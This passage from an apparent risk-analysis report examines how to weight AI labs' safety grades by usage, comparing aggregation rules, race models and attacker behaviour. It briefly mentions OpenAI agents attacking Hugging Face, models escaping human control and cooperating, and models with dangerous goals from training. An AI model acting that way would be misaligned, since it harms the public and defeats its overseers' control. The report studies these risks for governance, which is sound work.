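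The complaint becomes stronger if a rater multiplies the existing grade by an extra weight for release breadth. Mistral would then lose marks for having no control over downloaded models and receive a higher exposure weight for the same reason. To avoid this, a rater could remove from the practice score the indicators that depend on control after release, and account for them in the exposure weight instead. The practice score would then cover how carefully the company decided to release the model and what it did beforehand.

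Mistral's argument about scrutiny is strong. Researchers can examine open weights without asking the developer's permission and publish results it dislikes. Outside reviewers of closed models often depend on the company's cooperation, as METR did when Anthropic had the right to veto its review.

However, a model's published weights alone don't show outsiders how the company trained or tested it, or what its staff knew when they released it. If researchers find a dangerous ability after publication, the developer can't recall the copies. Giving outside testers access before release would provide some of the scrutiny that published weights allow, while the developer still had time to act on the findings.

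Open models can also limit the power of the leading labs. A customer who can run a model independently is less exposed to a supplier that raises prices, withdraws access or changes what its model will discuss. The protection is partial, because the best open models trail the best closed ones by months, and running them at scale requires chips that fairly few companies own. Mistral also exercises power when it publishes weights, because it decides what is safe for everyone else and nobody can reverse the decision.

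None of this would appear in an exposure score for misuse or accidents, because concentrated power is a different harm. A rater who takes that harm seriously should score it separately, giving high exposure to labs that control widely used closed models and lower exposure to those that let customers leave with a working copy of the model. Mistral might do well on this score and badly on the misuse score. Subtracting one score from the other would hide a disagreement about which harm matters more.

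## Does weighting reverse the published ranking?

Weighting reverses the order of some labs in the Future of Life Institute's index, but the result depends on how much more risk a lower grade implies. If risk rises in proportion to the practice deficit, Anthropic almost certainly contributes more risk than Mistral. If each grade point lost multiplies risk by ten, Mistral probably contributes more, despite its much smaller business.

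### The break-even ratio

A lab's practice deficit is 4.3, the value of an A+, minus its score. The deficit is 1.64 for Anthropic and 3.97 for Mistral. Mistral's is 2.4 times as large, so the two weighted scores are equal when Anthropic's exposure is 2.4 times Mistral's. Above that ratio, Anthropic contributes more risk despite its better grade.

| Better-graded lab | Deficit | Worse-graded lab | Deficit | Break-even ratio |
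|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.64 | Mistral | 3.97 | 2.4 |
| OpenAI | 2.02 | xAI | 3.65 | 1.8 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.29 | DeepSeek | 3.83 | 1.7 |

The top of the scale matters little here. The Future of Life Institute's web page lists an A, worth 4.0, as the highest grade, and with that maximum the ratios become 2.7, 1.9 and 1.8.

Anthropic ranks first in the index and Mistral ranks last, so no other pair of labs has a higher break-even ratio. Even a lab with a score of zero would have a deficit only 2.6 times Anthropic's. Labs can differ a hundredfold in exposure, so exposure will determine the result of almost any comparison between a very large lab and a very small one.

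Revenue is the only measure with figures for both Anthropic and Mistral. Mistral's annualized revenue was "north of $400 million" in February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Mistral Pushes EU AI Freedom as Revenues Top $400 Million*. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year. Its later growth figures imply about $11.6 billion for the second quarter, which leaves $4.7 billion for the first quarter, or about $19 billion annualized. That is about 47 times Mistral's revenue. If Mistral charged a tenth as much for the same work, Anthropic would still be used nearly five times as much.

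The other measures probably give the same result. Mistral would need more than 100 million monthly users to keep the higher weighted score, and it doesn't publish a user count. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* announced a €3 billion funding round, which would pay for roughly a month of Anthropic's computing at its third-quarter rate.

Open weights are the main reason for doubt, because Mistral earns nothing when people download its models and run them elsewhere. This unpaid use would have to be about 18 times as large as the paid use to bring the ratio down from 47 to 2.4. Mistral's models would then occupy about 490,000 H100 equivalents, or some 2.5% of the world total, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts at around 20 million. That share seems high for a company of Mistral's size, but nobody has measured it. Counting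 Mistral's own chips wouldn't be enough to measure it, because the company is building data centres partly for its customers and also lets them run its models on their own hardware, as VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Vibe, expands into industrial AI* describes.

OpenAI and xAI also change places on most measures. ChatGPT had about nine times as many monthly users as Grok in spring 2026, and OpenAI had 2.8 times as much computing power as xAI at the end of 2025. Both figures exceed the break-even ratio of 1.8. But the margin on computing power is small. If OpenAI had 25% less than Epoch AI estimates and xAI had 25% more, the ratio would be 1.7 and xAI would keep the higher weighted score.

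Revenue gives the opposite result for this pair. SpaceX's AI revenue is about $30 billion a year and OpenAI's is roughly $37 billion, a ratio of only 1.2. But SpaceX's figure includes income from leasing out computing capacity. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* puts xAI's revenue below $1 billion a year in late 2025, so xAI's own models probably earn only a small part of the $30 billion.

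The evidence on Google DeepMind and DeepSeek is poor. VoxBooster's *AI Chatbot Statistics 2026*, a software vendor's compilation, gives DeepSeek 97 million monthly users in April 2025. Thirteen months later, Sensor Tower's estimate for Gemini was about seven times that. The compilation also gives Claude only 12.5 million users, a twentieth of Sensor Tower's estimate, so its numbers deserve little trust. Still, DeepSeek would keep the higher weighted score on its own services only if it had about 400 million users or nearly as much computing power as Meta, and neither seems likely.

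### Five labs together

These pairs match labs near the top of the index with labs near the bottom, which makes reversal look more general than it is. Five labs have figures for both users and computing power:

| Lab | Deficit | H100 equivalents (millions) | Deficit × computing power | Monthly users (millions) | Deficit × users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2.29 | 1.58 | 3.6 | 662 | 1,520 |
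| OpenAI | 2.02 | 1.74 | 3.5 | 1,100 | 2,220 |
| Meta | 2.98 | 1.00 | 3.0 | 1,000 | 2,980 |
| xAI | 3.65 | 0.62 | 2.3 | 117 | 430 |
| Anthropic | 1.64 | 1.19 | 2.0 | 245 | 400 |

(The user figures are Sensor Tower's estimates for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the companies' own counts for Meta and xAI.)

xAI has the worst grade of the five but the second-lowest weighted score on both measures. Anthropic has the best grade and also the lowest weighted score, so multiplying by exposure doesn't push the top-rated lab to the top of the risk table.

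However, Anthropic's position could easily change. If a failure of an Anthropic model did 20% more damage than a failure of an xAI model, because the Anthropic model was more capable, Anthropic would pass xAI on both measures. If Anthropic's computing power has quadrupled since the December 2025 estimates, in line with its spending, xAI's must have grown about 3.5-fold for xAI's weighted score to remain higher.

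Anthropic also passes OpenAI if revenue is the weight. The break-even ratio for those two is 1.2, and Anthropic's revenue is about 1.8 times OpenAI's. Part of that gap comes from accounting. Epoch AI explains that when customers buy tokens through a cloud platform, OpenAI books only its own cut and Anthropic books the full price. Correcting for this difference would have to cut Anthropic's revenue by a third to restore the original order.

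### How much risk is a grade point worth?

The calculation so far assumes that every grade point adds the same amount of risk, so that falling from an A to a B is as bad as falling from a D to an F. Nobody has shown this. Each lost point might instead multiply the risk, and the break-even ratios would then be much higher:

| Pair | Equal steps | Risk doubles per point | Risk triples per point | Risk rises tenfold per point |
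|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Mistral | 2.4 | 5.0 | 13 | 214 |
| OpenAI and xAI | 1.8 | 3.1 | 6.0 | 43 |
| Google DeepMind and DeepSeek | 1.7 | 2.9 | 5.4 | 35 |

Anthropic and Mistral are 2.33 points apart, for example, so the tenfold column gives 10^2.33, or about 214. Comparing these thresholds with the exposure figures shows which reversals survive:

| Comparison | Exposure ratio | Equal steps | Doubling | Tripling | Tenfold |
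|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Mistral, revenue | 47 | Reverses | Reverses | Reverses | No |
| OpenAI and xAI, users | 9.4 | Reverses | Reverses | Reverses | No |
| OpenAI and xAI, computing power | 2.8 | Reverses | No | No | No |
| Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, users | 6.8 | Reverses | Reverses | Reverses | No |

The reversals based on users and revenue disappear once a one-point difference in grade changes risk by a factor of somewhere between 3.5 and 5. At a factor of ten, weighting the five labs by computing power reproduces the institute's order exactly, and weighting them by users changes it only by moving Meta above xAI as the largest source of risk.

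Accounting for capability could restore some of the lost reversals. Anthropic's revenue ratio of 47 falls short of the required 214 by a factor of 4.5, so Anthropic would contribute more risk than Mistral if each of its failures did at least 4.5 times as much damage as one of Mistral's. If damage grew in line with METR's time horizons, which double about every 3.6 months, an eight-month capability lead would be enough.

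There may not be a single multiplier per grade point. In Gray Swan's tests, attacks seeking help with chemical weapons succeeded about four times as often against a Google DeepMind model as against an OpenAI one, yet the two labs' scores are only 0.27 points apart. Even with a tenfold difference per point, that gap would imply less than a twofold difference.

### Why multiplying grades is unsound

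The choice between these columns is arbitrary because letter grades are an ordinal scale, which ranks items but doesn't measure the gaps between them. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) uses school grades as an example. An A is better than a B, but the grades don't show that a D student knows half as much as a B student. Multiplication requires a ratio scale, such as weight or distance, on which zero means none and twice the number means twice the amount.

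Users and computing power are already on ratio scales, but the practice score isn't. Converting an F to 0 and an A+ to 4.3 makes the grades easy to average but doesn't turn them into failure rates. Measuring each lab's deficit from an A+ doesn't solve this either, because a deficit of zero would imply that a lab with straight A+ grades caused no harm however many people used its models.

Ordinal scores can rank a smaller risk above a larger one even when every rating is accurate. In one of Krisper's examples, a car leaks half a litre of oil a week and a plane leaks 100 litres every six months. On scales of 1 to 4, the car gets 2 for the size of its leak and 3 for frequency, which makes 6. The plane gets 4 for size and 1 for frequency, which makes 4. The car therefore looks worse, although it leaks 26 litres a year and the plane leaks 200. (Krisper puts the car's total at about 100 litres,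 which is an arithmetic slip and doesn't affect the order.)

Safety engineers know this problem from risk matrices, grids that combine a frequency rating with a severity rating. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes. The institute's scale can do this at the bottom, where a lab that does almost nothing about safety can get the same F as a lab that does nothing.

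Cox found that for hazards whose frequency falls as their severity rises, a risk matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to poorer decisions than choosing at random. Similarly, the AI labs with the largest exposure tend to have the smallest practice deficits. Among the five labs above, deficits vary by a factor of 2.2 and computing power by a factor of 2.8, but deficit multiplied by computing power varies by a factor of only 1.9. Because the two partly cancel, the differences between weighted scores are small, and errors in either factor could easily change the order. For example, Google DeepMind's weighted score is only 3% above OpenAI's.

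The consultant Douglas Hubbard has made similar criticisms of scoring methods in general, including in *Problems with scoring methods and ordinal scales in risk assessment* (2010), written with Dylan Evans. According to the blog post *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), many official standards endorse such methods, but Hubbard considers them flawed and advises caution. The post adds that the scores and weights can be highly subjective. An AI rater who picks the "equal steps" column is also making a subjective choice, even if it doesn't look like one.

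This criticism applies to using a grade as the failure rate, not to the formula for risk contributed, which multiplies a failure rate by volume and severity. Krisper recommends that kind of calculation, with real quantities and explicit ranges of uncertainty.

### When a low score reflects silence

A lab that publishes little may get a worse grade than its practices deserve. Suppose Mistral's practices are as good as Meta's, and it would have scored 1.32 instead of 0.33 if it had published as much. Its break-even ratio with Anthropic would fall from 2.4 to 1.8 with equal steps, and from 214 to 22 with tenfold steps. Anthropic's revenue is 47 times Mistral's, so Anthropic would then contribute more risk than Mistral even with tenfold steps.

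Correcting for silence therefore makes reversal more likely, while steeper grade steps make it less likely. A rater who considers only one of these problems will be too confident about whether weighting reverses the ranking.

The grades offer some evidence about which labs scored lower because they disclosed little. The Current Harms domain relies less on company documents than the other domains because it includes benchmark results and past incidents. Alibaba Cloud got a C- there, close to Google DeepMind's C, but in Risk Assessment it got an F and Google DeepMind got a C+. Alibaba Cloud's overall deficit is 1.5 times Google DeepMind's, but its Current Harms deficit is only 1.1 times as large. Reviewers also described Alibaba Cloud's benchmark performance as stronger than expected.

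The same argument helps Mistral and xAI much less, as both got an F in Current Harms. The Future of Life Institute specifically advises Mistral to improve its weak results on safety benchmarks, and it found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. xAI may have a team it doesn't discuss, but it had answered the survey in earlier editions and stopped this time, so it knew what reviewers were looking for.

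A lab that discloses little may also have worse practices than its score implies, because a company has little reason to publicise a test it skipped or a safeguard that failed. A rater should therefore widen the range for such a lab in both directions.

### Other ways to combine the factors

Raters who want to keep exposure from dominating the score could multiply the deficit by the logarithm of exposure, which rises by the same amount each time exposure grows tenfold. With revenue in millions of dollars, Anthropic's weight would be 4.3 and Mistral's 2.6. The ratio between them is only 1.6, so Mistral would keep the higher weighted score.

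That result depends on the unit of revenue. With revenue in thousands of dollars, the ratio falls to 1.3, and with revenue in billions, Mistral's weight is negative. The method also implies that a lab with ten times as many users causes only slightly more harm, which makes no sense for accidents that happen one conversation at a time.

A rater can validly add the logarithms of both factors, because that is equivalent to multiplying the factors. Carmakers do something similar under ISO 26262, a safety standard for vehicle electronics. Krisper explains that they rate a hazard's severity, exposure and controllability on roughly logarithmic scales and add the ranks. Adding a lab's practice deficit to the base-10 logarithm of its exposure would be valid if each grade point meant ten times the risk, but adding them doesn't establish that it does.

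A two-axis chart avoids the problem by keeping practice and exposure separate. One lab is then clearly riskier than another only if it is worse on both axes. This requires no assumption about the size of a grade point, but it leaves many pairs unranked. If exposure is measured by computing power, the chart ranks two of the ten pairs among the five labs above, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind each worse than Anthropic. If exposure is measured by users, it ranks four.

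The Center for AI Safety's dashboard separates capability and risk in this way. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro topped both capability leaderboards at its release in late 2025 but ranked only ninth for safety. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked second on average for capability and first for safety. The separate rankings show that Gemini's problem was its behaviour as well as its power, which a single multiplied score would hide. However, a regulator often can't use the dashboard to decide which lab to inspect first.

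Investors already use a formula that combines exposure with management. Morningstar Sustainalytics' *ESG Risk Ratings* (2024) estimates how far environmental, social and governance problems threaten a company's economic value:

**unmanaged risk = exposure − (manageable share × exposure × management score)**

The manageable share is the part of the risk that a company could in theory control, which ranges from 30% to 100%. In Sustainalytics' own example, a company has an exposure of 8.1, a manageable share of 90% and a management score of 31.9%. Its management covers 2.3 points of the risk and leaves 5.8.

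Applying the formula to OpenAI and xAI, with computing power as exposure and each lab's grade as a percentage of 4.3, gives:

| Step | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (million H100 equivalents) | 1.74 | 0.62 |
| Manageable part, at 90% | 1.57 | 0.56 |
| Management score | 53% | 15% |
| Managed risk | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Unmanaged risk | 0.91 | 0.54 |

OpenAI's unmanaged risk is 1.7 times xAI's, so the order of this pair reverses again. If only 30% of the risk were manageable, the ratio would be about 2.5, because OpenAI's better practices could reduce less of the risk.

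The formula contains a subtraction, but it can be rewritten as a product: exposure × (1 − manageable share × management score). If all the risk is manageable, the break-even ratios are the same as those from the practice deficit. The formula is useful because it also accounts for unmanageable risk. If 90% of the risk is manageable, a lab with perfect practices still keeps a tenth of its exposure as risk, so its risk can't reach zero while people are using its models.

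The Sustainalytics method doesn't solve the ordinal problem, though. An analyst gives a "weak" environmental policy 25 points and a "strong" one 75, but the strong policy may not prevent three times as much harm. Exposure is also a score. An industry's exposure to an issue runs from 2 to 10 before analysts adjust it for the company, so a rater who used that scale for AI labs would compress a hundredfold difference in use into a much smaller one. With a manageable share of 90%, Anthropic would have the higher unmanaged risk if it scored 10 for exposure and Mistral scored 2, but Mistral would have the higher risk if it scored 5. The method also measures danger to the company's value, which may differ from danger to the public.

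### What an index would need to publish

The multiplication would be sound only if an index replaced the practice grade with a failure rate for each kind of harm. For misuse, this could be the share of realistic attempts that get dangerous help, and for agents, the number of serious accidents per million agent-hours. Outside testers would have to run the same tests on every lab's models, in the versions people use, and publish a range for each result. Labs and hosting companies would also have to publish matching usage figures.

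Governance and disclosure could stay in the index as a separate grade. They matter for trust and for a lab's future behavior, but they are hard to convert into failures per million conversations. When a lab refuses to answer, the index could include two scores for it, one that counts missing evidence as bad practice and one that leaves it out. Readers could then see whether a reversal in the ranking depends on how the missing evidence is scored.

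The institute could start to test its existing scale without waiting for better data from the labs. It has published four editions since November 2024, so it could compare each lab's grade in one edition with its rate of serious incidents per million users before the next. If labs graded one point lower had about three times the rate, a rater would have some basis for the "tripling" column. With only nine companies and a handful of incidents, the estimate would be rough, and less open labs might report fewer of their incidents. The rater would also learn little about catastrophes that have not yet happened.

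## When does the least careful lab matter more than the largest?

The least careful lab can matter more than the largest when a single failure anywhere would be a disaster, or when attackers can choose the model with the weakest safeguards. In both cases, the lab's models must be capable of causing the harm. The largest lab usually matters more for harms that add up over many uses, such as bad medical advice.

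An exposure-weighted score assumes that harm builds up with use. It weights each lab's failure rate by its share of use and adds the results. Other aggregation rules can rank a different lab first using the same figures.

### Three labs and four rules

Imagine that three labs share a market. The largest has a 60% share and a 2% probability of failure, the middle lab has 35% and 3%, and the smallest has 5% and 20%. A rater could combine their risks in four ways:

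- Share-weighted sum: multiply each lab's failure probability by its share, then add the results.
- Independent chances: ignore the shares, treat each lab as a separate chance of disaster, and work out how likely it is that at least one lab fails.
- Winner only: assume that only the lab that wins the race to a very powerful AI can cause a disaster, and treat each lab's share as its chance of winning.
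- Weakest link: take the failure probability of the least safe lab as the risk for everyone.

| Rule | Total risk | Largest lab | Middle lab | Smallest lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share-weighted sum | 3.25% | 1.2 | 1.05 | 1.0 |
| Independent chances | 24% | 1.6 | 2.4 | 19 |
| Winner only | 3.25% | 1.2 | 1.05 | 1.0 |
| Weakest link | 20% | 0 | 0 | 17 |

The last three columns show how many percentage points the total would fall if that lab alone became perfectly safe.

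If the labs fail independently, the probability that none fails is 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.80, or about 76%, which leaves a 24% chance of disaster. If the smallest lab were perfectly safe, that chance would fall to 4.9%. The smallest lab, with a twentieth of the market, therefore accounts for about four fifths of the risk. Under the share-weighted and winner-only rules, the largest lab narrowly contributes the most risk. The smallest would overtake it if its failure probability rose from 20% to more than 24%.

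The percentages mean different things under different rules. In a share-weighted sum, 2% is a lab's failure rate per use, so 3.25% is the average failure rate across the market. Under the other rules, 2% is the chance that the lab causes one large disaster, or, in the winner-only case, the chance that it does so if it wins. A rater who knows only the rate per use can't apply the independent rule without working out how many opportunities the lab's models have to fail.

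*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes a weakest-link rule for public goods, which everyone in a community shares. Under this rule, the smallest contribution determines how much of the good everyone gets, whereas economists had traditionally assumed that the amount was the sum of all contributions. If each resident of a low-lying island maintains a stretch of dyke, the sea comes in at the lowest stretch, and raising the others achieves nothing. The paper also describes a best-shot rule, under which only the largest contribution counts. Safety research can work this way. If one lab discovers and publishes a reliable way to stop models from deceiving people, the second-best method hardly matters.

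The weakest-link and independent rules give similar totals here because the smallest lab accounts for most or all of each. The 24% figure assumes that the labs' failures are unrelated. The total would be 20%, as under the weakest-link rule, if the smallest lab failed whenever either of the others did, and 25% if no two labs could fail together. In this example, how much the failures overlap therefore matters far less than whether market share should count at all.

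### What if only the winner can cause a disaster?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the first team to build a very powerful AI decides the outcome for everyone. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and it avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level.

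A team's score in this race is its capability minus its safety level, so a careless team can beat a more capable one. A team with a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.8 scores 0.1 and loses to a team with a capability of 0.5 and a safety level of 0.3, which scores 0.2. The chance of disaster is then 70% instead of 20%. A rater who estimated the second team's chance of winning from its market share would miss the advantage it gains from being careless.

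The teams also respond to one another. Suppose they all know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. Armstrong and colleagues use e, for enmity, to describe how a team feels about a rival's success, from 0 (as good as its own success) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The leader is secure as long as the runner-up does at least as well by losing, so the highest safety level the leader can afford is:

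**s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1**

At an enmity of 1, a leader with an advantage of 0.2 can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. With an advantage of 0.5, the chance falls to 50%.

In this situation, the threat that the runner-up will cut corners makes the leader less careful, even though the runner-up itself causes no disaster. All the resulting risk comes from the leader's models, so an exposure-weighted score would attribute none of it to the runner-up. More competitors make the problem worse, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. With maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% for two teams and 83% for five.

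Labs could reduce this pressure by making it less bad to lose. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same model to study a promise by labs to donate part of any extremely large profits to good causes. If the winner donated half, and every lab valued the donations as highly as its own profits, enmity would in effect halve. The leader could then adopt twice as much safety, up to the maximum.

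Jensen and colleagues, whose equation relates safety to effort and performance, tried both the independent and the winner-only rules. In their model, a lab's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so labs with performances of 12, 7 and 1 would have chances of 60%, 35% and 5%. A lab that is behind therefore has a better chance than in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the highest score always wins.

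Jensen and colleagues compared labs that disagreed about how hard safety is to achieve. Which lab they would subsidise with cheaper computing power depended on which labs could cause a disaster. If only the winner could, and the disagreement was large enough, subsidising the more cautious lab was better in every case they tested. If each lab posed an independent risk, subsidising the more cautious lab was not reliably better.

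The three-lab example suggests one reason. If a subsidy moved the smallest lab's 5% chance of winning to the largest lab, the winner-only risk would fall from 3.25% to 2.35%. The independent risk would stay at 24%, because the smallest lab would still be running its models.

The winner-only rule has not described the industry well so far. Several labs have models within months of one another in capability, and OpenAI's agents were able to attack Hugging Face in July 2026 before any lab had won a race. The rule would fit better if one lab got far enough ahead to make all other labs' models irrelevant.

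### How a careless lab can lower other labs' standards

Large labs may also relax their safeguards because a rival has weaker ones. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues examined this practice in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit. Of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025, at least six indicated that they consider marginal risk, meaning the extra risk their own model adds to what rivals already offer.

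Anthropic and OpenAI reserved the right to lower their safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without comparable protection. OpenAI promised to stay more protective than that developer and to announce the change. Anthropic said it would also press the US government for regulation.

The two companies' reasoning resembles the weakest-link rule. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, a strict safeguard on one model may be a heavy burden and prevent little harm. Williams and colleagues object that a company can't easily verify a rival's capabilities or safeguards, and that the practice lets the least responsible developer set the standard for everyone. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

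Relaxing safeguards could do a lot of damage if the harm builds up with use. Suppose the two larger labs in the example respond to the smallest one by letting their failure rates double, to 4% and 6%. The share-weighted risk rises from 3.25% to 5.5%. The smallest lab still contributes only 1 percentage point, although its weak safeguards led the other two to add 2.25.

### Is the smallest lab capable of causing the disaster?

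The 24% total for independent chances holds only if the smallest lab's model can cause the disaster. If it can't, the lab's probability of causing that disaster is zero, however bad its practices are, and the total falls to 4.9%.

As with a capability threshold, a rater who is unsure whether the smallest lab's model is capable enough can multiply the 20% by the probability that it is. If that probability is 10%, the smallest lab has a 2% chance of causing the disaster, the same as the largest. If it is above 15%, the smallest lab is the riskiest of the three.

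*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could show that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe. Testers identify ways users or the model itself could cause one. They then design tasks that the model would have to be able to do for these to work, and check that it fails the tasks even after extra training on them. The argument has to hold in any realistic setting, including one where users have the weights and can remove every restriction. Testers also have to show that they haven't overlooked a strategy a determined user would find.

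A low position on a public leaderboard is much weaker evidence than this. A careless lab may never have run the necessary tests, in which case a rater has to estimate its model's capability from similar models and give a wide range.

Clymer and colleagues expect that as models improve, developers will rely less on the models' inability to cause serious harm, and more on controls that contain them or evidence that they behave as intended. A lab with poor practices would have few such controls and little such evidence ready when its models became capable of serious harm.

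### Accidents and loss of control

Accidents are the clearest case for the share-weighted sum. Williams and colleagues cite models that harm users' mental health, assist suicide attempts or give bad health advice. These harms grow with the number of people who use a poorly safeguarded model. A careless lab's chatbot doesn't endanger people who never use it, and its weaker safeguards give them no reason to switch to it. Williams and colleagues suggest that structural risks, which arise when AI changes the institutions and incentives around it, might also grow with deployment.

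Loss of control follows the independent rule more closely. Williams and colleagues point out that if one risky model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, two such models could double the probability (to 1.99%, if the chances are independent). Escaped models could increase the danger further by exchanging code or reinforcing each other's harmful behaviour, in which case the independent rule would underestimate the total risk.

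Size may still matter for loss of control, because a lab that runs more agents may give its models more opportunities to escape. Suppose each unit of computing power carries a 0.1% chance of disaster at a careful lab with 60 units, and a 1% chance at a careless lab with 5 units. If the chances are independent, the careful lab's total risk is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰, or 5.8%, and the careless lab's is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. The careful lab is slightly riskier overall, even though its risk per unit is one-tenth of the careless lab's.

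How much a model is used matters much less if the danger comes mainly from training. A model that came out of training with dangerous goals might eventually cause a disaster whether it ran on 5 units or 60. Each new model a lab trained would then be roughly one chance to fail, and the careless lab would be the greater danger.

Current evidence can't settle which account is closer to the truth. The Hugging Face attack somewhat supports the view that scale matters, since hundreds of agents took part. For loss of control, a rater could weight labs by computing power but set a minimum weight for any lab whose models might be capable of causing it. Otherwise, a small lab with a dangerous model would barely affect the total.

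### When does misuse depend on the weakest model?

For deliberate misuse, the answer depends on how attackers choose their models. In an example with 100 would-be attackers, each lab's failure probability is the chance that its model helps an attacker. If the attackers spread across the three labs as ordinary users do, about 3 get help. If they all go to the smallest lab, 20 get help. If each tries all three labs and the labs' failures are independent, about 24 get help.

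The smallest lab can matter most even if only a few attackers seek it out. If 1% of attackers go straight to it and the rest spread out by market share, its model helps about as many attackers as the largest lab's. If 6% go straight there, it supplies half of all the help attackers get, and if 50% do, it supplies 90%.

Williams and colleagues identify three conditions under which a lab could lower its safeguards to a competitor's level without raising the total risk of misuse. These conditions also determine how closely misuse follows the weakest-link rule.

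Attackers have to know that the model with weaker safeguards exists and can help them. They may not know this, because its dangerous capabilities might not be publicly known. They may instead turn to a famous model, even if it is less capable. The well-known lab's safeguards can then prevent harm even though an easier route is available.

Attackers also need to be able to switch models easily. Williams and colleagues think they probably can in most cases, but models differ in how much computing power they need and how hard they are to set up. Moving from a closed service to open weights can be especially hard. Someone who already uses a large lab's model might give up if it refuses, or keep trying to get around its safeguards, instead of learning to run another one.

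Finally, the weakest-link rule holds only if attackers gain nothing from using two models together. Williams and colleagues consider this unlikely, because models have different strengths. If 20 of the 100 attackers would succeed with the weakest model alone, but 30 would succeed by combining it with a careful lab's stronger model, the careful lab could prevent ten successes by improving its safeguards, which the weakest-link rule would not count.

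The rule also works badly when two labs are equally weak. If either model is enough for an attacker, fixing only one prevents nothing, so each developer can claim that its own safeguards make no difference. Williams and colleagues compare this to a person who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. No single mine could have prevented the cancer by taking precautions, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold each company liable. Risk contributed is similar because it includes the misuse that passes through each weak model.

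### Do attackers shop around?

Most attackers have to choose from models that other people have built. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre expected that by 2027 only highly capable states would have the resources to build their own AI models for cyberattacks, according to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*. It expected the remaining groups, which are the majority, to use off-the-shelf models.

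In November 2026, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that attackers were combining automated tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Johnson also quotes Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, as saying that the safeguards on older open models were easy to overcome and that the models had worked well enough for many attackers.

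This is good evidence that attackers look for cheap and available models, but weaker evidence that they look for the least careful lab, because low prices would attract them even if every model had the same safeguards. Illegal resellers may also be selling access to closed models from labs with much better grades. In that case, the weak point may be how those labs control accounts, and the attacks still use their models.

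The attacks also didn't require the most advanced capabilities. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC found that attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Many labs, including some behind the frontier, have models capable enough for attacks like these.

Fewer labs have models that can help with harder attacks. In 2026, Lawfare described an independent evaluation in which the Chinese open-weight model Kimi 2.5 was competitive with leading closed models on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The model's developer could therefore be the weakest link for routine attacks but contribute little to attacks that depend on discovering new flaws.

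The least careful of the capable labs can also be a large one. The research non-profit FAR.AI found in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that safeguards against serious misuse differed more than a hundredfold in strength across four leading models. A rater who looked for weak safeguards only at small or lagging companies could miss the most important cases.

### Choosing a rule for each harm

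A rater should weight a lab's safety practices by how much its models are used when the harm is an accident, or misuse by someone who asks whichever chatbot they already have. The largest labs will usually contribute most of these harms, unless a smaller lab's failure rate is high enough to offset its lower use.

Misuse by determined attackers depends more on the least careful lab whose models are capable enough to cause the harm than on the largest lab. The rater has to identify that lab separately for each harm. Better-protected labs should still get some weight, because attackers don't always know which model has the weakest safeguards and may combine it with others. Estimating what share of attackers choose their model deliberately would be more useful than a precise count of each lab's users.

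An assessment of loss-of-control risk should count every lab with a capable model and give more weight to those that use more computing power. A small, careless lab could then count for more than a large, careful one, but only if its models could realistically escape control and do serious damage.

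## Does a careful lab look worse merely by growing?

A careful lab's weighted score rises as it gains users, even if those users come from a more dangerous rival and the public becomes safer. Suppose a careful lab causes one serious harm a year per million users and a careless lab causes five. Together they have 100 million users.

| Careful lab's share of users | Its harms | Careless lab's harms | Total |
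|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 400 | 420 |
| 60% | 60 | 200 | 260 |

The careful lab's score triples while total harm falls by 38%. If a rater published only the weighted scores, the lab would seem three times as dangerous as before. The lab could fairly complain that its growth had prevented 160 harms a year.

The objection is right that a weighted score is a poor measure of how well a lab behaves, but the score isn't wrong, because the 60 harms are real. The lab's failure rate is still one per million, and publishing it next to the score, like the modifier in a workers' compensation premium, would show that growth explains the increase. The higher score also reflects how much now depends on the lab's safeguards. If its failure rate doubled, there would be 20 more harms a year at its original size and 60 more at its new one.

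### When does growth stop helping?

The example assumes that total use stays the same, so the careful lab gains users only when the careless lab loses them. Every million people who switch prevent four harms, but every million who had not used AI before add one. The careful lab gains 40 million users in each row below:

| Users from the careless lab | New to AI | Careful lab's harms | Careless lab's harms | Total |
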